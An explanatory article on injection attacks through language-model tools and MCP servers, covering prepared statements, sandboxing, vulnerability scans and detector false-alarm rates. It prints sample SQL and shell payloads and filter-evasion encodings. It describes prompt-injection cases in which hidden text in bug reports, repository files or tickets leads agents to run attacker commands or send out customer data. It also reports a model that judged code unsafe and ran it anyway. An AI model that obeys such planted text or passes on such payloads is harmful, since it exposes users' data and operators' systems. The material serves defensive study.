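# Defences against SQL, shell and code injection through language model tools: parameterised interfaces and sandboxing

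## What is an interpreter payload, and how does it differ from prompt injection?

A language model produces text and cannot by itself look up an order or delete a file, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions that the surrounding application runs when the model requests them. Each request, or *tool call*, is a structured message that names a function and gives its arguments. Many tools pass those arguments to an *interpreter*, a program that parses text and executes it. Database engines that run SQL, the query language of most relational databases, are interpreters. So are the shell, which runs typed commands on an operating system, and the Python runtime.

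*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction, such as a line in a web page telling any model that reads it to forward the user's email. An *interpreter payload* targets the program behind a tool. Its harm comes from how an interpreter parses or executes the text, regardless of how the model understands it. The model may copy the payload into a tool call just as it would copy a postcode.

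Interpreter payloads are much older than language models. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, has separate entries for SQL injection, command injection and code injection, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) traces all three to applications that mishandle untrusted input. The paper also treats prompt injection as a modern form of these flaws. In every case data ends up working as an instruction, but the systems that act on the instruction differ. A SQL engine follows a fixed grammar, so it parses a given query into the same structure every time. A language model has no such grammar for telling instructions from data, and a sentence that steers one model may have no effect on another.

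### One tool call from start to finish

Many applications now find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic proposed in 2024. An MCP server offers tools, and a client inside the application calls them for the model. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides this exchange into five steps. An invented example shows what happens at each.

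Suppose a shop runs a support assistant with a tool called `find_orders`. At registration, the server publishes the tool's name, a description in plain words and a schema listing its arguments, here a single one called `customer_name`. The application puts all this into the model's context. Then a customer types a request: where is my order, the name is Maria Jones. The model reads the request alongside the list of tools, picks `find_orders` and fills in the argument. Its output is a short piece of JSON, a common text format for structured data:

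```
{"name": "find_orders",
 "arguments": {"customer_name": "Maria Jones"}}
```

The client sends this call to the server, where the tool's code takes the name out of the JSON and looks it up. The result goes back to the model, which either calls another tool or writes a reply to the customer.

The fourth of these steps is the one that matters for interpreter payloads, and it happens inside the tool's code, which the model cannot see. Shi and colleagues point out that registration exposes only the tool's metadata, so the model cannot know whether the code will treat the name safely or paste it into a command. The metadata seldom helps. Shi and colleagues collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers and found that 65 per cent stated only the tool's basic function, while 7 per cent included any security restriction or guidance against misuse. Under 2 per cent of the descriptions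 of individual arguments were security-aware.

### A quotation mark in a name

`find_orders` is a *fixed-template tool*, meaning its developer wrote the query and the model supplies only a value. However, the developer built the query by joining strings.

```
query = "SELECT id, item, status FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer_name + "'"
```

The line that hands `query` to the database is the *sink*, the point in a tool's code where a value reaches an interpreter, a file system or a network request. With the name Maria Jones the database receives a sensible query:

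```
SELECT id, item, status FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Maria Jones'
```

In SQL, single quotation marks show where a piece of text begins and ends. Now let the name be `' OR '1'='1`. The code joins the same three strings, and the result is this:

```
SELECT id, item, status FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the "name" closes the text that the developer opened, so the database parses the rest as SQL. The condition now matches any row where the customer is blank or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the query returns every order in the shop.

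Ordinary input can break the query's structure through the same defect that an attacker exploits. Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, mention the surname O'Brian. If a customer's name is O'Brian and it is passed to `find_orders`, the apostrophe ends the text after the O, the remaining letters make no sense as SQL, and the database returns an error.

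Su and Wassermann proposed an exact definition of such attacks that is still useful. It relies on the tree that a parser builds from a query, with the whole statement at the root and single words and symbols as the leaves. In the query for Maria Jones, one node covers exactly the text that came from the user, which is the contents of a string. In the query with the payload, no node covers exactly the user's text, because that text includes the end of one string, the operator OR, a comparison sign and most of a second string. A query is an attack under this definition if it parses successfully and some piece of input in it does not fit under a single node of a permitted kind. O'Brian's query does not parse, so it counts as a bug rather than an attack.

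Whether a string is an interpreter payload therefore depends on where it is inserted. In Su and Wassermann's example, `DROP TABLE employee` is a destructive statement in one query and harmless text inside quotation marks in another. A payload also does not need to contain a quotation mark. When a query compares a number, the developer writes no quotation marks around the value, so an input of `2 OR 1=1` changes the query's structure without containing any.

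The shell has the same weakness with different punctuation. Suppose a tool lists a customer's files by running this line of Python:

```
os.system("ls orders/" + customer_name)
```

A name of `jones; whoami` produces two commands, because a semicolon separates commands in the shell. The shell lists a folder and then runs `whoami`, which prints the name of the account that the tool runs under. That is harmless, but an attacker could replace `whoami` with any other command.

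### Why the schema does not catch it

The call's schema does not stop this. A server can reject calls that do not conform to the declared format, but `find_orders` declares `customer_name` as a `string`. JSON Schema's *string*, the reference page for that type, defines it as text that may contain Unicode characters. The bare number 42 would fail this check, but `' OR '1'='1` passes because it is text.

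Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tools, includes two example tools that each take a string argument. A weather tool's `location` argument is meant for a city name or zip code, while the `query` argument of `execute_sql` is meant for a complete SQL query.

JSON escaping does not prevent SQL injection. A double quotation mark inside a JSON string needs a backslash before it, but the server's JSON parser removes the backslash, and a single quotation mark doesn't need one. The tool's code therefore receives the attacker's exact characters. Because JSON and SQL have different grammars, text that stays inside a JSON string may still end a SQL string early and be read as part of the query.

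A developer can add limits on length, or a pattern that the string must match. These are optional, and patterns are easy to get wrong. JSON Schema counts a string as valid if the pattern matches *anywhere* inside it, so a pattern requiring "one or more letters" accepts the payload above on the strength of the letters in OR. Tying the pattern to the start and end of the string fixes that. If it then allows only letters and spaces, it turns away O'Brian; if the developer lets the apostrophe back in for O'Brian's sake, this gets through:

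```
' OR 'a' LIKE 'a
```

The payload contains only letters, spaces and apostrophes, and it has the same effect on the query as before. Narrower types give better protection. A number cannot contain a quotation mark or the word OR, so a lookup by order number could close this route entirely, but a lookup by name cannot be restricted in this way. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but checking a name against the tool's schema confirms only that it is a string.

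### Three ways for a tool call to do harm

The order lookup is one of three cases that are worth keeping apart, because different components fail in them and different defences apply.

`find_orders`, as written above, mishandles a value. The attack targets the interpreter, here the database, which runs the attacker's text as though the developer had written it. The model may have done nothing wrong, since it passed on the name that the customer typed. The mistake is in the tool's code and can be fixed there by stopping values from becoming part of the query's structure. Prepared statements do this for SQL.

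Akamai, a network and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found this flaw in the one for Apache Doris, an analytics database. The tool took a query and, as a separate argument, a database name. The server validated the query but not the name, which it placed at the front of the SQL string, so an attacker could put their own statements in the name argument. Apache issued a patch in December 2025. The tool was mostly meant to run queries that somebody else had written, but the vulnerability was in a minor argument, so it is worth checking each argument as well as the tool as a whole.

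**An influenced program.** A *free-form tool* runs a whole query, command or program that the model has written, so an attacker has no template to break out of and instead influences what the model writes. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a chatbot of this kind, connected to a database account that could read every table and run any type of statement. When a visitor asked in plain English for the contents of the users table, the model wrote `SELECT * FROM users` and the application ran it. An attacker can also leave the instruction in data that the model will read later.

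Here the attacker has deceived the model, and the interpreter has worked as designed. The visitor's sentence is the prompt injection, and the query the model wrote is the interpreter payload. Su and Wassermann's definition is no use here because it compares the input with the parts of the query that the programmer wrote, and the programmer wrote none of this one. The test would pass every query if the rules permit a whole statement as input, and block every query if they do not.

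The operator can still limit what the program can do once it runs. One way is to apply *least privilege*, giving the tool only the permissions its task needs, so that the database account behind the chatbot cannot read the users table. Commands and code can also run in a *sandbox*, which limits the files, network addresses, system calls and resources they can use. Instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that prompt injection could bypass a prompt that forbade dangerous SQL operations.

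**An ordinary call can have a harmful purpose.** Even after the developer repairs `find_orders` so that no name can alter the query, a stranger can still tell the assistant that his name is Maria Jones and receive her orders. The call is well formed and runs the query the developer intended, and the only problem is that the person asking is not Maria Jones.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case very close to this. A shop's public chatbot accepted an order number, passed it to a lookup function and reported the result. Neither the chatbot nor the function checked whether the user owned the order. Asking for the contact details on an order number produced another customer's email address, and further requests, some covering several orders at once, produced names and shipping addresses. The order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million to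 try, and the shop had not limited the rate of requests.

A plain request was enough to persuade the model. It acted as a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate access that someone without access gets to act for them. Neither a SQL parser nor a scan for suspicious punctuation would have detected a problem. The check has to be in the tool or behind it, where code can compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer's identity without relying on the model. A person can also confirm calls for sensitive actions, and the MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

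How often a persuaded model makes such a call depends a good deal on the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application in which an assistant answers questions about concerts using a tool that fetches any web address it receives. They tried five attack scenarios on seven language models, asking the assistant in various ways to fetch addresses inside the server that outsiders cannot reach. Susceptibility varied substantially between models, even though the application had the same flaw in every test. A developer who relies on the model to refuse may therefore change a product's security by switching models, without changing the tool's code.

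### Attacks that use both

In practice, the two kinds of attack overlap, because each can help the other get past an obstacle. A model is an unreliable filter for interpreter payloads, but it may still refuse to pass on a customer number full of quotation marks. An attacker who expects this can include an explanation for the quotation marks.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) gives a shortened example from an authorised test of an account-management system in which several models passed work to one another. The message is disguised as an internal task for the account manager, and the session is described as an authorised diagnostic of SQL vulnerabilities. The instructions are to call the tool that shows a customer's details, using as the customer number the same `' OR '1'='1` that broke the order lookup, and to display the raw database response.

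McHugh's scheme is meant to let analysts record such a message by its parts rather than as one long string. It has seven components. Five describe the text itself: the carrier (the innocent-looking material around the attack), concealment, the context-break that makes the language model treat what follows as a fresh instruction, privilege escalation, and the payload. The other two describe how the text got in and how the results get out. In the example, the persuasion and the SQL get separate labels within one record. The talk of an authorised diagnostic is recorded as privilege escalation, specifically capability abuse, in which the attacker steers permissions the model already has. (The other type, alignment bypass, defeats a model's training to refuse.) The SQL is recorded under the payload, with one field for the sink and another for how the argument is manipulated. McHugh offers the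 scheme for analysis only, and warns that the likeness to SQL injection is a poor guide to mitigation.

He adds that detectors which look only at chat and detectors which look only at SQL "each miss half of the attack", though the paper tests no detectors. The claim is also truer of understanding the attack than of stopping it, because the message needed both halves to work and blocking either would have been enough. If the model had declined the odd customer number, the database would never have received it. If the tool had handled the number safely, the database would have searched for a customer with that number and found none, however persuasive the message was.

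Persuading the model can also give an attacker access to a vulnerable server. Many MCP servers run on a developer's own machine, where outsiders can't send them anything directly. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration by the security firm Snyk against a server that built cloud-management commands unsafely and ran them. The attacker hides an instruction in a file in a code repository, telling the model to add something to the end of every command it sends to that server. The developer opens the file with a coding assistant and later makes an innocent request for a list of storage folders, and the assistant sends the command with the addition. The flaw was an ordinary command injection in the server, which the attacker reached through the model.

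SQL injection can also come first and lead to prompt injection. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a support desk whose assistant reads customers' tickets from a database, using a reference MCP server that Anthropic had published as a sample and archived in May 2025. The attacker submits a ticket whose text closes the developer's SQL statement and creates a second ticket, already marked as open, that contains instructions for a model. Because the second ticket was never pending, it bypasses any check for prompt injection on pending tickets. When the assistant processes the open tickets, it reads the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker. Trend Micro presented this as an illustration, not as an attack that had happened. The sample server was clearly marked as not for production use, but developers had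 copied it more than 5,000 times.

Most of the evidence on combined attacks comes from demonstrations, authorised tests and single disclosed flaws. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) made an earlier attempt to classify these attacks in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, and acknowledged that few studies had looked at how often they succeed in the wild.

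## How common are these flaws in the tools that models call?

The code of thousands of MCP servers is public, so researchers can count the flaws in it. The share of servers they report as flawed ranges from less than 1 per cent to 86 per cent, mostly because the studies searched in different ways and counted different things.

### Tracing a value from the argument to the sink

The crudest way to search is to look for lines that resemble a known mistake. These two lines of Python both build a shell command by joining strings:

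```
os.system("tail -n " + str(MAX_LINES) + " orders.log")
os.system("ls orders/" + customer_name)
```

A search for `os.system` followed by a plus sign flags both a line that adds `MAX_LINES` to a shell command and a line that adds `customer_name`. If the developer set `MAX_LINES` to 20 at the top of the file and `customer_name` arrived in a tool call, only the second line is a flaw. Telling them apart requires tracing where each value came from, which the two lines don't show.

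*Taint analysis* first marks as tainted every value that an outsider could influence, which in an MCP server means the parameters of its tools. It then follows those values through the program. When the code copies a tainted value into another variable, joins it to a string or passes it to another function, the result is tainted too. The analysis raises an alert if tainted text reaches a sink without first being made safe for that sink.

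```
def list_orders(customer_name):
    folder = "orders/" + customer_name
    show(folder)

def show(path):
    os.system("ls " + path)
```

Here `customer_name` is tainted from the start, so `folder` is tainted, and so is `path`, although nothing in the function `show` refers to customers. The text reaches `os.system` unchanged, and the analysis raises an alert. If `show` had first passed the path through `shlex.quote`, a Python function that makes the shell treat a value as a single piece of text, there would be no alert for command injection. There might still be one for file access, since a quoted path can still point to somebody else's folder.

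The analysis works from the source code without running the program, but somebody has to list the sinks and the treatments that count as safe. It misses any unlisted sink, and it can raise a false alarm when a developer has written a valid check that isn't on the list.

### What a scan of 39,884 repositories found

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied taint analysis to open-source MCP servers on GitHub. They collected 47,647 public repositories and kept the 39,884 that held servers written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, after discarding clients, documentation and copies of other repositories.

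The paper's system, also called VIPER-MCP, searches for command injection, *server-side request forgery* and *path traversal*. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address of the attacker's choosing, often one inside a private network. In path traversal, a file path leads out of the folder the developer meant to expose. VIPER-MCP lists 71 functions that can run a command, 94 that make web requests and 202 that access files.

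An alert shows only that a route exists in the code. A condition elsewhere may block it, or a model may never fill in the argument in a harmful way. Sun and colleagues therefore ran the flagged servers with recording code attached to the sinks, connected a language model as an ordinary application would, and gave the model requests meant to trigger the flaw. They counted a flaw only if the model called the intended tool, the attacker's value reached the sink and the run had a visible effect. They confirmed 106 flaws, all previously unknown. These have so far received 67 identifiers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue of flaws in specific products.

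One of the flaws was in a desktop-automation agent with about 11,000 stars on GitHub. A tool for writing files put the destination path inside a shell command that ran with administrator rights, and the tool's description did not indicate this.

Dividing 106 by 39,884 gives about 0.27 per cent, but this is a poor estimate of how many servers are vulnerable because almost every step of the method leaves out real flaws. Sun and colleagues counted only new flaws, so any that others had already published are missing. They did not search for SQL injection or code injection. They also excluded tools that run any command they receive, because that is the tools' purpose. Servers that need an outside service may not have worked in the test environment. And because the researchers removed copied repositories, a flaw in a popular template counts at most once, however many people run that template.

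The count also depends on how well the search triggers flaws. In a separate test on 130 servers already known to be vulnerable, the system triggered a flaw in 120 when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When Sun and colleagues substituted combinations of five other models, the best pairing triggered a flaw in 88. A better search might well have confirmed more than 106 flaws in the same code.

This code therefore contained at least 106 previously unknown flaws, and possibly far more. The count is little help in estimating the risk of picking a server and using it, because a public repository may have thousands of users or none.

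### How much does a scanner miss if it does not trace the code?

A comparison with two existing scanners used the same 130 vulnerable servers and 130 others that two security experts had audited and judged free of such flaws. MCPSafetyScanner uses several language model agents to probe a running server from outside. Cisco's MCP Scanner uses a language model to judge tool descriptions and other metadata. Neither scanner traces how values move through the code.

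| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Sound servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had itself found 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 had flaws published by other people. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that their system does not cover, such as SQL injection, so all ten must be among those 63. VIPER-MCP therefore missed about 16 per cent of the servers it had not helped to select, compared with 7.7 per cent of all 130.

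VIPER-MCP still does better than the other two scanners. Even if they had missed all 67, they would also have missed at least 16 and 28 of the remaining 63, while VIPER-MCP missed ten. The Cisco scanner's errors also make sense because it reads tool descriptions, and a description can be alarming when the code is sound, or bland when the tool pastes its argument into a shell.

VIPER-MCP reports a flaw only after triggering it, so the absence of false alarms is unsurprising. This confirmation takes time. On a random sample of 500 servers, the code analysis took under a minute and a half on average, and the whole process took about 15 minutes.

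### Models that rewrite the argument

Sun and colleagues found that models often changed suspicious arguments before calling a tool. In one server, a tool pasted a file path into a shell command. On one attempt the model filled in a normal file path, and on a later one it escaped the quotation marks in the payload and sent a harmless string. In another server, a tool expected a web address containing a project number. When the attack replaced the number with a file path, the model put a number back.

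This stops some attacks and makes a flaw in a tool's code harder to reach through a model than through a plain web form. But nobody designed it as a defence, and an automated search that adjusted its requests after each failure got the payload through intact on both servers, within five rounds on one and eight on the other.

Changing the model under attack made little difference. Sun and colleagues tested five models in that role. With the most effective of the five running the search, the system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, whichever model it attacked. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had found large differences between models in their concert application, but they used a fixed set of scenarios. A likely explanation is that models differ in how they respond to a particular attempt, but that repeated attempts reduce the effect of those differences. None of the five was among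 the strongest models of 2026, so a better one may resist for longer. However, the main scan used GPT-5.4 throughout and still produced 106 working attacks.

An attacker may be able to bypass the model and call a server's tools directly, with any arguments they like. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026. Of the 464 that answered on one day, nearly a quarter let anyone call their tools without credentials.

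### Why the published rates disagree

The four studies each counted something different. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate, and *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports the lowest. Padilla's figure falls between them, as does an earlier and much-cited one from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

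| Study | Sample | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers with over 100 GitHub stars | Servers with any weakness that static analysis flagged | 191 (86.0%) |
| Padilla | 414 servers reachable over the internet | Servers with a finding in a category that covers shell, system command and SQL injection | 38 (9.2%) |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Servers with a general software vulnerability, according to static scanners | 7.2% |
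| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry | Servers with command or code injection, corrected for false alarms | 0.18% |

The 86 per cent includes flaws other than injection. Kumar and colleagues recorded 15,962 alerts, over half of which concerned missing authorisation or missing or faulty authentication. Such alerts may matter little for a server that only its owner can reach. SQL injection made up 6.7 per cent of the total, or roughly 1,070 alerts, which could be spread over many servers or concentrated in a few. The alerts are also unconfirmed. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to draft 54 of their search queries and refined them until they ran reliably, but a query that runs reliably can still flag sound code.

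Kraishan's scanner looked for text patterns, much like the search for `os.system` and a plus sign, and flagged command or code injection in 152 servers, or 1.06 per cent. He checked 42 of the flagged cases by hand and found that seven were real. Applying that proportion to the whole set leaves about 25 servers, or 0.18 per cent. His patterns were far more accurate for flaws visible in a single line, such as a software dependency with no fixed version, where 39 of 42 were real. They did badly on injection because text patterns cannot trace the flow of data to show whether a string from outside ever reaches a shell.

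Kraishan's correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for flaws the scanner missed, so he treats the result as a lower bound. He checked 120 files that the scanner had passed and found no injection flaws, but that sample is too small to be reassuring. If one in a thousand of the 248,817 scanned files held a missed flaw, about 250 files would be affected, yet a sample of 120 would probably contain none of them. He also labelled every case alone and counted the undecidable ones as false alarms.

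The figure from Hasan and colleagues covers general vulnerabilities of several kinds, so it isn't an injection rate either. The two studies also report different rates of *tool poisoning*, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Hasan and colleagues reported it in 5.5 per cent of servers. Kraishan's scanner found it in none of 14,353, though he notes that his patterns would have missed disguised instructions. Differences between the detectors probably explain much of that gap, as Kraishan suggests they may for vulnerability rates in general.

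Padilla's study is the only one of the four that sent test inputs to live servers, and it confirmed at least one case of SQL injection. The 38 servers in the table are not all proven to be flawed, because his tool counted several signals as evidence of injection, including a reply that repeated the test input, which a server can do without executing it. Across all categories, he judged 68 vulnerabilities solid enough to report. Servers that respond to anyone on the open internet are also unlikely to be typical. Padilla also found 687 tools that offered shell execution without access controls, but many of these would not count as flaws under Sun and colleagues' rules, because they do what their developers intended.

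Published vulnerabilities give some idea of which flaws are most common, but not of how many tools have them. Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from CVE entries, security advisories and reported issues. Of these, 27 were command injections, nine were path traversals, two were SQL injections and two were code injections. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 CVE records and accepted 24 as genuine MCP vulnerabilities, mostly of critical or high severity. Most involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. These collections reflect what people chose to look for, and the low count for SQL injection may be partly because fewer people have looked for it. For example, VIPER-MCP, the most thorough search so far, would not have found SQL injections.

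Choosing a popular server offers little protection. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* analysed 9,695 servers and concluded that popularity, activity and verification badges do not reliably indicate security. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings. Popular servers did somewhat better after he adjusted for the size and age of the code, but they also tend to be larger, and larger servers had more findings. Most of those findings concerned servers open to the network rather than injection, so the evidence on injection is indirect.

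### Two proprietary agents

All these studies concern MCP servers, mostly open-source ones. Proprietary agents can also be vulnerable, although a company that reviews its code before release might be expected to do better. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorised attempts by a team at IBM Research to break into proprietary agents in 2025. Both times, the testers obtained a shell inside the *container*, the packaged environment in which the cloud platform ran each agent. Two systems are too few to estimate a rate, and the testers had the source code of at least one of them, although they believe that a determined attacker could have managed without it.

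One assistant read bug reports in code repositories and proposed fixes. Its terminal tool accepted only commands on an approved list and rejected certain dangerous options, but some approved commands could start other programs through lesser-known features that the filter did not block. An attacker only had to post a bug report containing instructions to the model, which could be hidden so that they did not appear on the web page. The instructions took effect when the repository's owner asked the assistant to look at the report. The assistant's container also had access to stored copies of other repositories that used the service.

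The other system was a platform on which customers built their own chatbots. Its tools included a Python interpreter. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to a machine they controlled, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also add their own tools and run them from a debugging page without going through the model, so the model could not refuse to run unsafe code.

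Both agents were vulnerable mainly because they had free-form tools, not because a value slipped into a developer's fixed command. A search for tainted parameters would miss these tools because they were working as designed. When Eykholt and colleagues asked what had protected the systems before the tests, the developers of the bug-fixing assistant said that an owner who requested its help had consented to anything it did. The other protections were the command filter and the existing cloud infrastructure, which had previously hosted ordinary applications with a fixed set of functions. Those applications did not write and run new code in response to text from strangers.

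## Why do text classifiers miss SQL and shell payloads?

The bug-fixing assistant's command filter tried to stop attacks by checking text before a tool ran it. A *text classifier* is a more general check that labels text as malicious or benign before anything uses it. Developers can use one to check user messages, tool-call arguments or tool results without changing the tool's code.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found that the widely used open-source prompt injection detectors all combine the same few techniques: hand-written patterns, a neural network trained on labelled attacks, and a search for similar text among past attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a well-known trained classifier. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, it labels a single prompt as benign or malicious and focuses on explicit prompt injections and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts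 to make a model drop its safety training.

There are three reasons to expect text classifiers to miss SQL and shell payloads. Their training data is mostly natural language, they have no information about the sink on which the harm depends, and the interpreter's parser may turn the characters into something the classifier did not check. However, there seems to be no published test of mainstream prompt-injection classifiers on SQL and shell arguments, so this expectation rests on the make-up of their training data and on reasoning, with some support from tests on other kinds of text.

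### Training data made of sentences

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCP-AttackBench, a set of attacks for testing MCP defences. Of its 70,448 samples, 68,172 are jailbreak instructions, which the researchers made by combining 38 templates with 1,837 instructions written by GPT-4. Only 647 are code payloads (519 command injections and 128 SQL injections). A classifier could label all 647 as benign and still detect 99 per cent of the attacks.

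Code payloads may have made up a larger share of the attacks used for Xing and colleagues' own classifier. They trained and tested it on a subset of 2,153 attacks and 3,105 benign tool descriptions. They do not say how many of the 2,153 were code payloads, but if they kept all 647, the share would be 30 per cent. The classifier caught 93.5 per cent of attacks overall, but the paper does not break this down by type, so its detection rate for SQL is unknown.

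*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a small test of mainstream products on three explicit jailbreak-style texts and five payload examples. Prompt Guard 2 flagged all three jailbreak-style texts but none of the payloads. A classifier from the security company Protect AI flagged the same three texts and three of the payloads. A scanner that uses Prompt Guard flagged one payload, so the way an application prepares the text may also affect the result. Five examples are too few to rank the products, and the test covered text that an agent receives, not the arguments it sends to a database or shell.

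Adding SQL and shell samples to the training data would fix a shortage of them, but it would not give the classifier information about where a string will be sent.

### The same string at two sinks

The name `' OR '1'='1` exposed every order when `find_orders` joined it to the query, but the same name is harmless if the tool sends it separately from the query. A classifier that receives only the string must give it the same label in both cases. If "malicious" means that the string will do harm, one of those labels is wrong, however well the classifier was trained.

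The error hardly matters for this string, because no customer has that name and the shop loses nothing by rejecting it everywhere. It matters more when legitimate text resembles code. Customers of a database company may paste SQL into support tickets, and a programmer may search a repository for `rm -rf`, a shell command that deletes folders, to find the scripts that use it.

With a free-form tool, every legitimate argument is a query or a program. The same query, `SELECT * FROM users`, might be an administrator's routine check or the theft that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian described, depending on who asked and what that person is allowed to read.

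Some checks use information beyond the string. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail in which a language model compares each proposed tool call with the user's goal. This could stop an assistant from deleting files when the user asked about the weather. But when a customer wants an order looked up, a call to `find_orders` fits that goal whatever name the customer typed. The model might still detect that the name is strange, but it isn't instructed to check for that.

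Another approach is to check the code around the value. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes an open-source security system that uses Prompt Guard against jailbreaks and a separate code analyser, CodeShield, against insecure code. In one of its scenarios, a coding assistant finds a popular web post that builds a SQL query by joining strings. The paper notes that this is "not a prompt injection" because the post is a sincere but insecure example. CodeShield can catch the mistake because it examines the line where the query is built, while a classifier that receives a customer's name at run time is not given that line.

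### What the parser makes of the text

A classifier works on the characters it receives, while an interpreter acts on the structure that its parser builds from them. These can differ even for a simple tool call:

```
{"customer_name": "\u0027 OR \u00271\u0027=\u00271"}
```

In JSON, `\u0027` is another way to write a single quotation mark. If all four quotation marks in the familiar payload `' OR '1'='1` are written this way, a rule that searches the raw message for single quotation marks finds none. The server's JSON parser then decodes them, and the tool receives the original payload.

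Checking the argument after the JSON parser has decoded it solves this, but the interpreter may transform the text again. For example, `who''ami` runs the program `whoami`, because the shell removes the empty quotation marks before it looks for a program. A filter that searches for `whoami` would miss this command.

One response is to check several versions of the text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) describe a defence they developed, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. Its rule engine converts lookalike letters to ordinary ones, decodes common encodings such as Base64, and checks four versions of each input against 93 patterns. This catches some disguised payloads, but it relies on assumptions about how later programs will decode the input. For example, a web server decodes `%27` into a quotation mark, while a SQL engine leaves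 it as three characters. The right version to check therefore also depends on the sink.

The same mismatch affects firewalls that filter web requests. *WAFFLED* (2025) bypassed them by exploiting differences between how they and the applications behind them parsed requests, and argued that strict adherence to web standards could prevent every bypass it found. A tool argument is harder to check this way because its meaning depends on the query around it. A checker with the whole query and the database's own parser could apply Su and Wassermann's definition, but it would be doing much more than labelling text.

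### Detectors built for SQL and shell commands

Pattern matching can still detect interpreter payloads in text. MCP-Guard, the defence that Xing and colleagues tested on their benchmark, begins with pattern detectors, each for one type of attack. Its SQL detector classified 96.31 per cent of samples correctly, and its shell detector 94.32 per cent. Both detected nearly 97 per cent of the attacks they were built for, in about a tenth of a millisecond or less.

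One of the SQL patterns matches two hyphens, or the word OR or AND, followed at any point by an equals sign or the word LIKE. It catches `' OR '1'='1` and also `2 OR 1=1`, which a search for quotation marks would miss. It does not catch `2 OR 2>1`, which has the same effect on a query, but the paper prints only examples of its patterns, and another may cover that case. The pattern would also flag a harmless product search such as `colour = red AND size = large`.

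The detectors had a fairly easy test. Xing and colleagues adapted their SQL samples from a public dataset and their command injections from a public list of payloads, so the samples were mostly well-known attacks. Nobody modified the payloads to evade the patterns. Each detector was also tested only on the type of attack it was designed for, but real tool calls are not labelled with which detector to use.

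When Xing and colleagues ran all the pattern detectors together on the full validation set, the detectors caught only 38.89 per cent of attacks. The drop is partly because the full set includes attacks written in ordinary language, which SQL and shell patterns are not meant to catch. But the researchers had also narrowed the keywords and raised the match threshold, because the original settings flagged too many benign samples. The high scores for the separate detectors appear to predate this change. The paper does not report how many SQL payloads the SQL detector caught afterwards.

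### One attack in 10,000 calls

An operator needs to know a detector's *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless calls that it flags. Xing and colleagues do not report this rate, but it can be calculated for their SQL detector from the recall, precision and accuracy that they do report. *Recall*, the share of attacks that the detector flagged, was 96.72 per cent. *Precision*, the share of its alarms that were right, was 95.93 per cent, and accuracy was 96.31 per cent.

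These figures fit a test with 122 attacks and 122 benign samples, in which the detector caught 118 attacks and raised five false alarms:

```
recall              = 118 / 122 = 96.72%
precision           = 118 / 123 = 95.93%
accuracy            = 235 / 244 = 96.31%
false-positive rate =   5 / 122 =  4.1%
```

A false-positive rate of 4.1 per cent looks tolerable when half the samples are attacks. In normal use, attacks are likely to be much rarer. Suppose that one call in every 10,000 is a SQL injection:

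```
false alarms = 9,999 × 0.041 ≈ 410
real alarms  =     1 × 0.967 ≈ 1
```

The operator gets about 411 alarms for one attack. If the detector blocks calls automatically, it also blocks about 410 legitimate ones. If it refers them to a person, that person must read hundreds of harmless calls for each harmful one and may well stop paying attention. The shell detector's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 8.1 per cent, or roughly 810 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent.

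The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will vary between tools. The 4.1 per cent rests on only five false alarms, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent. The benign samples in MCP-Guard's main evaluation were tool descriptions, which are a poor guide to how a detector handles customers' names. A field that holds only names would probably produce fewer false alarms, since few names contain an equals sign, while a field for technical support questions might produce more.

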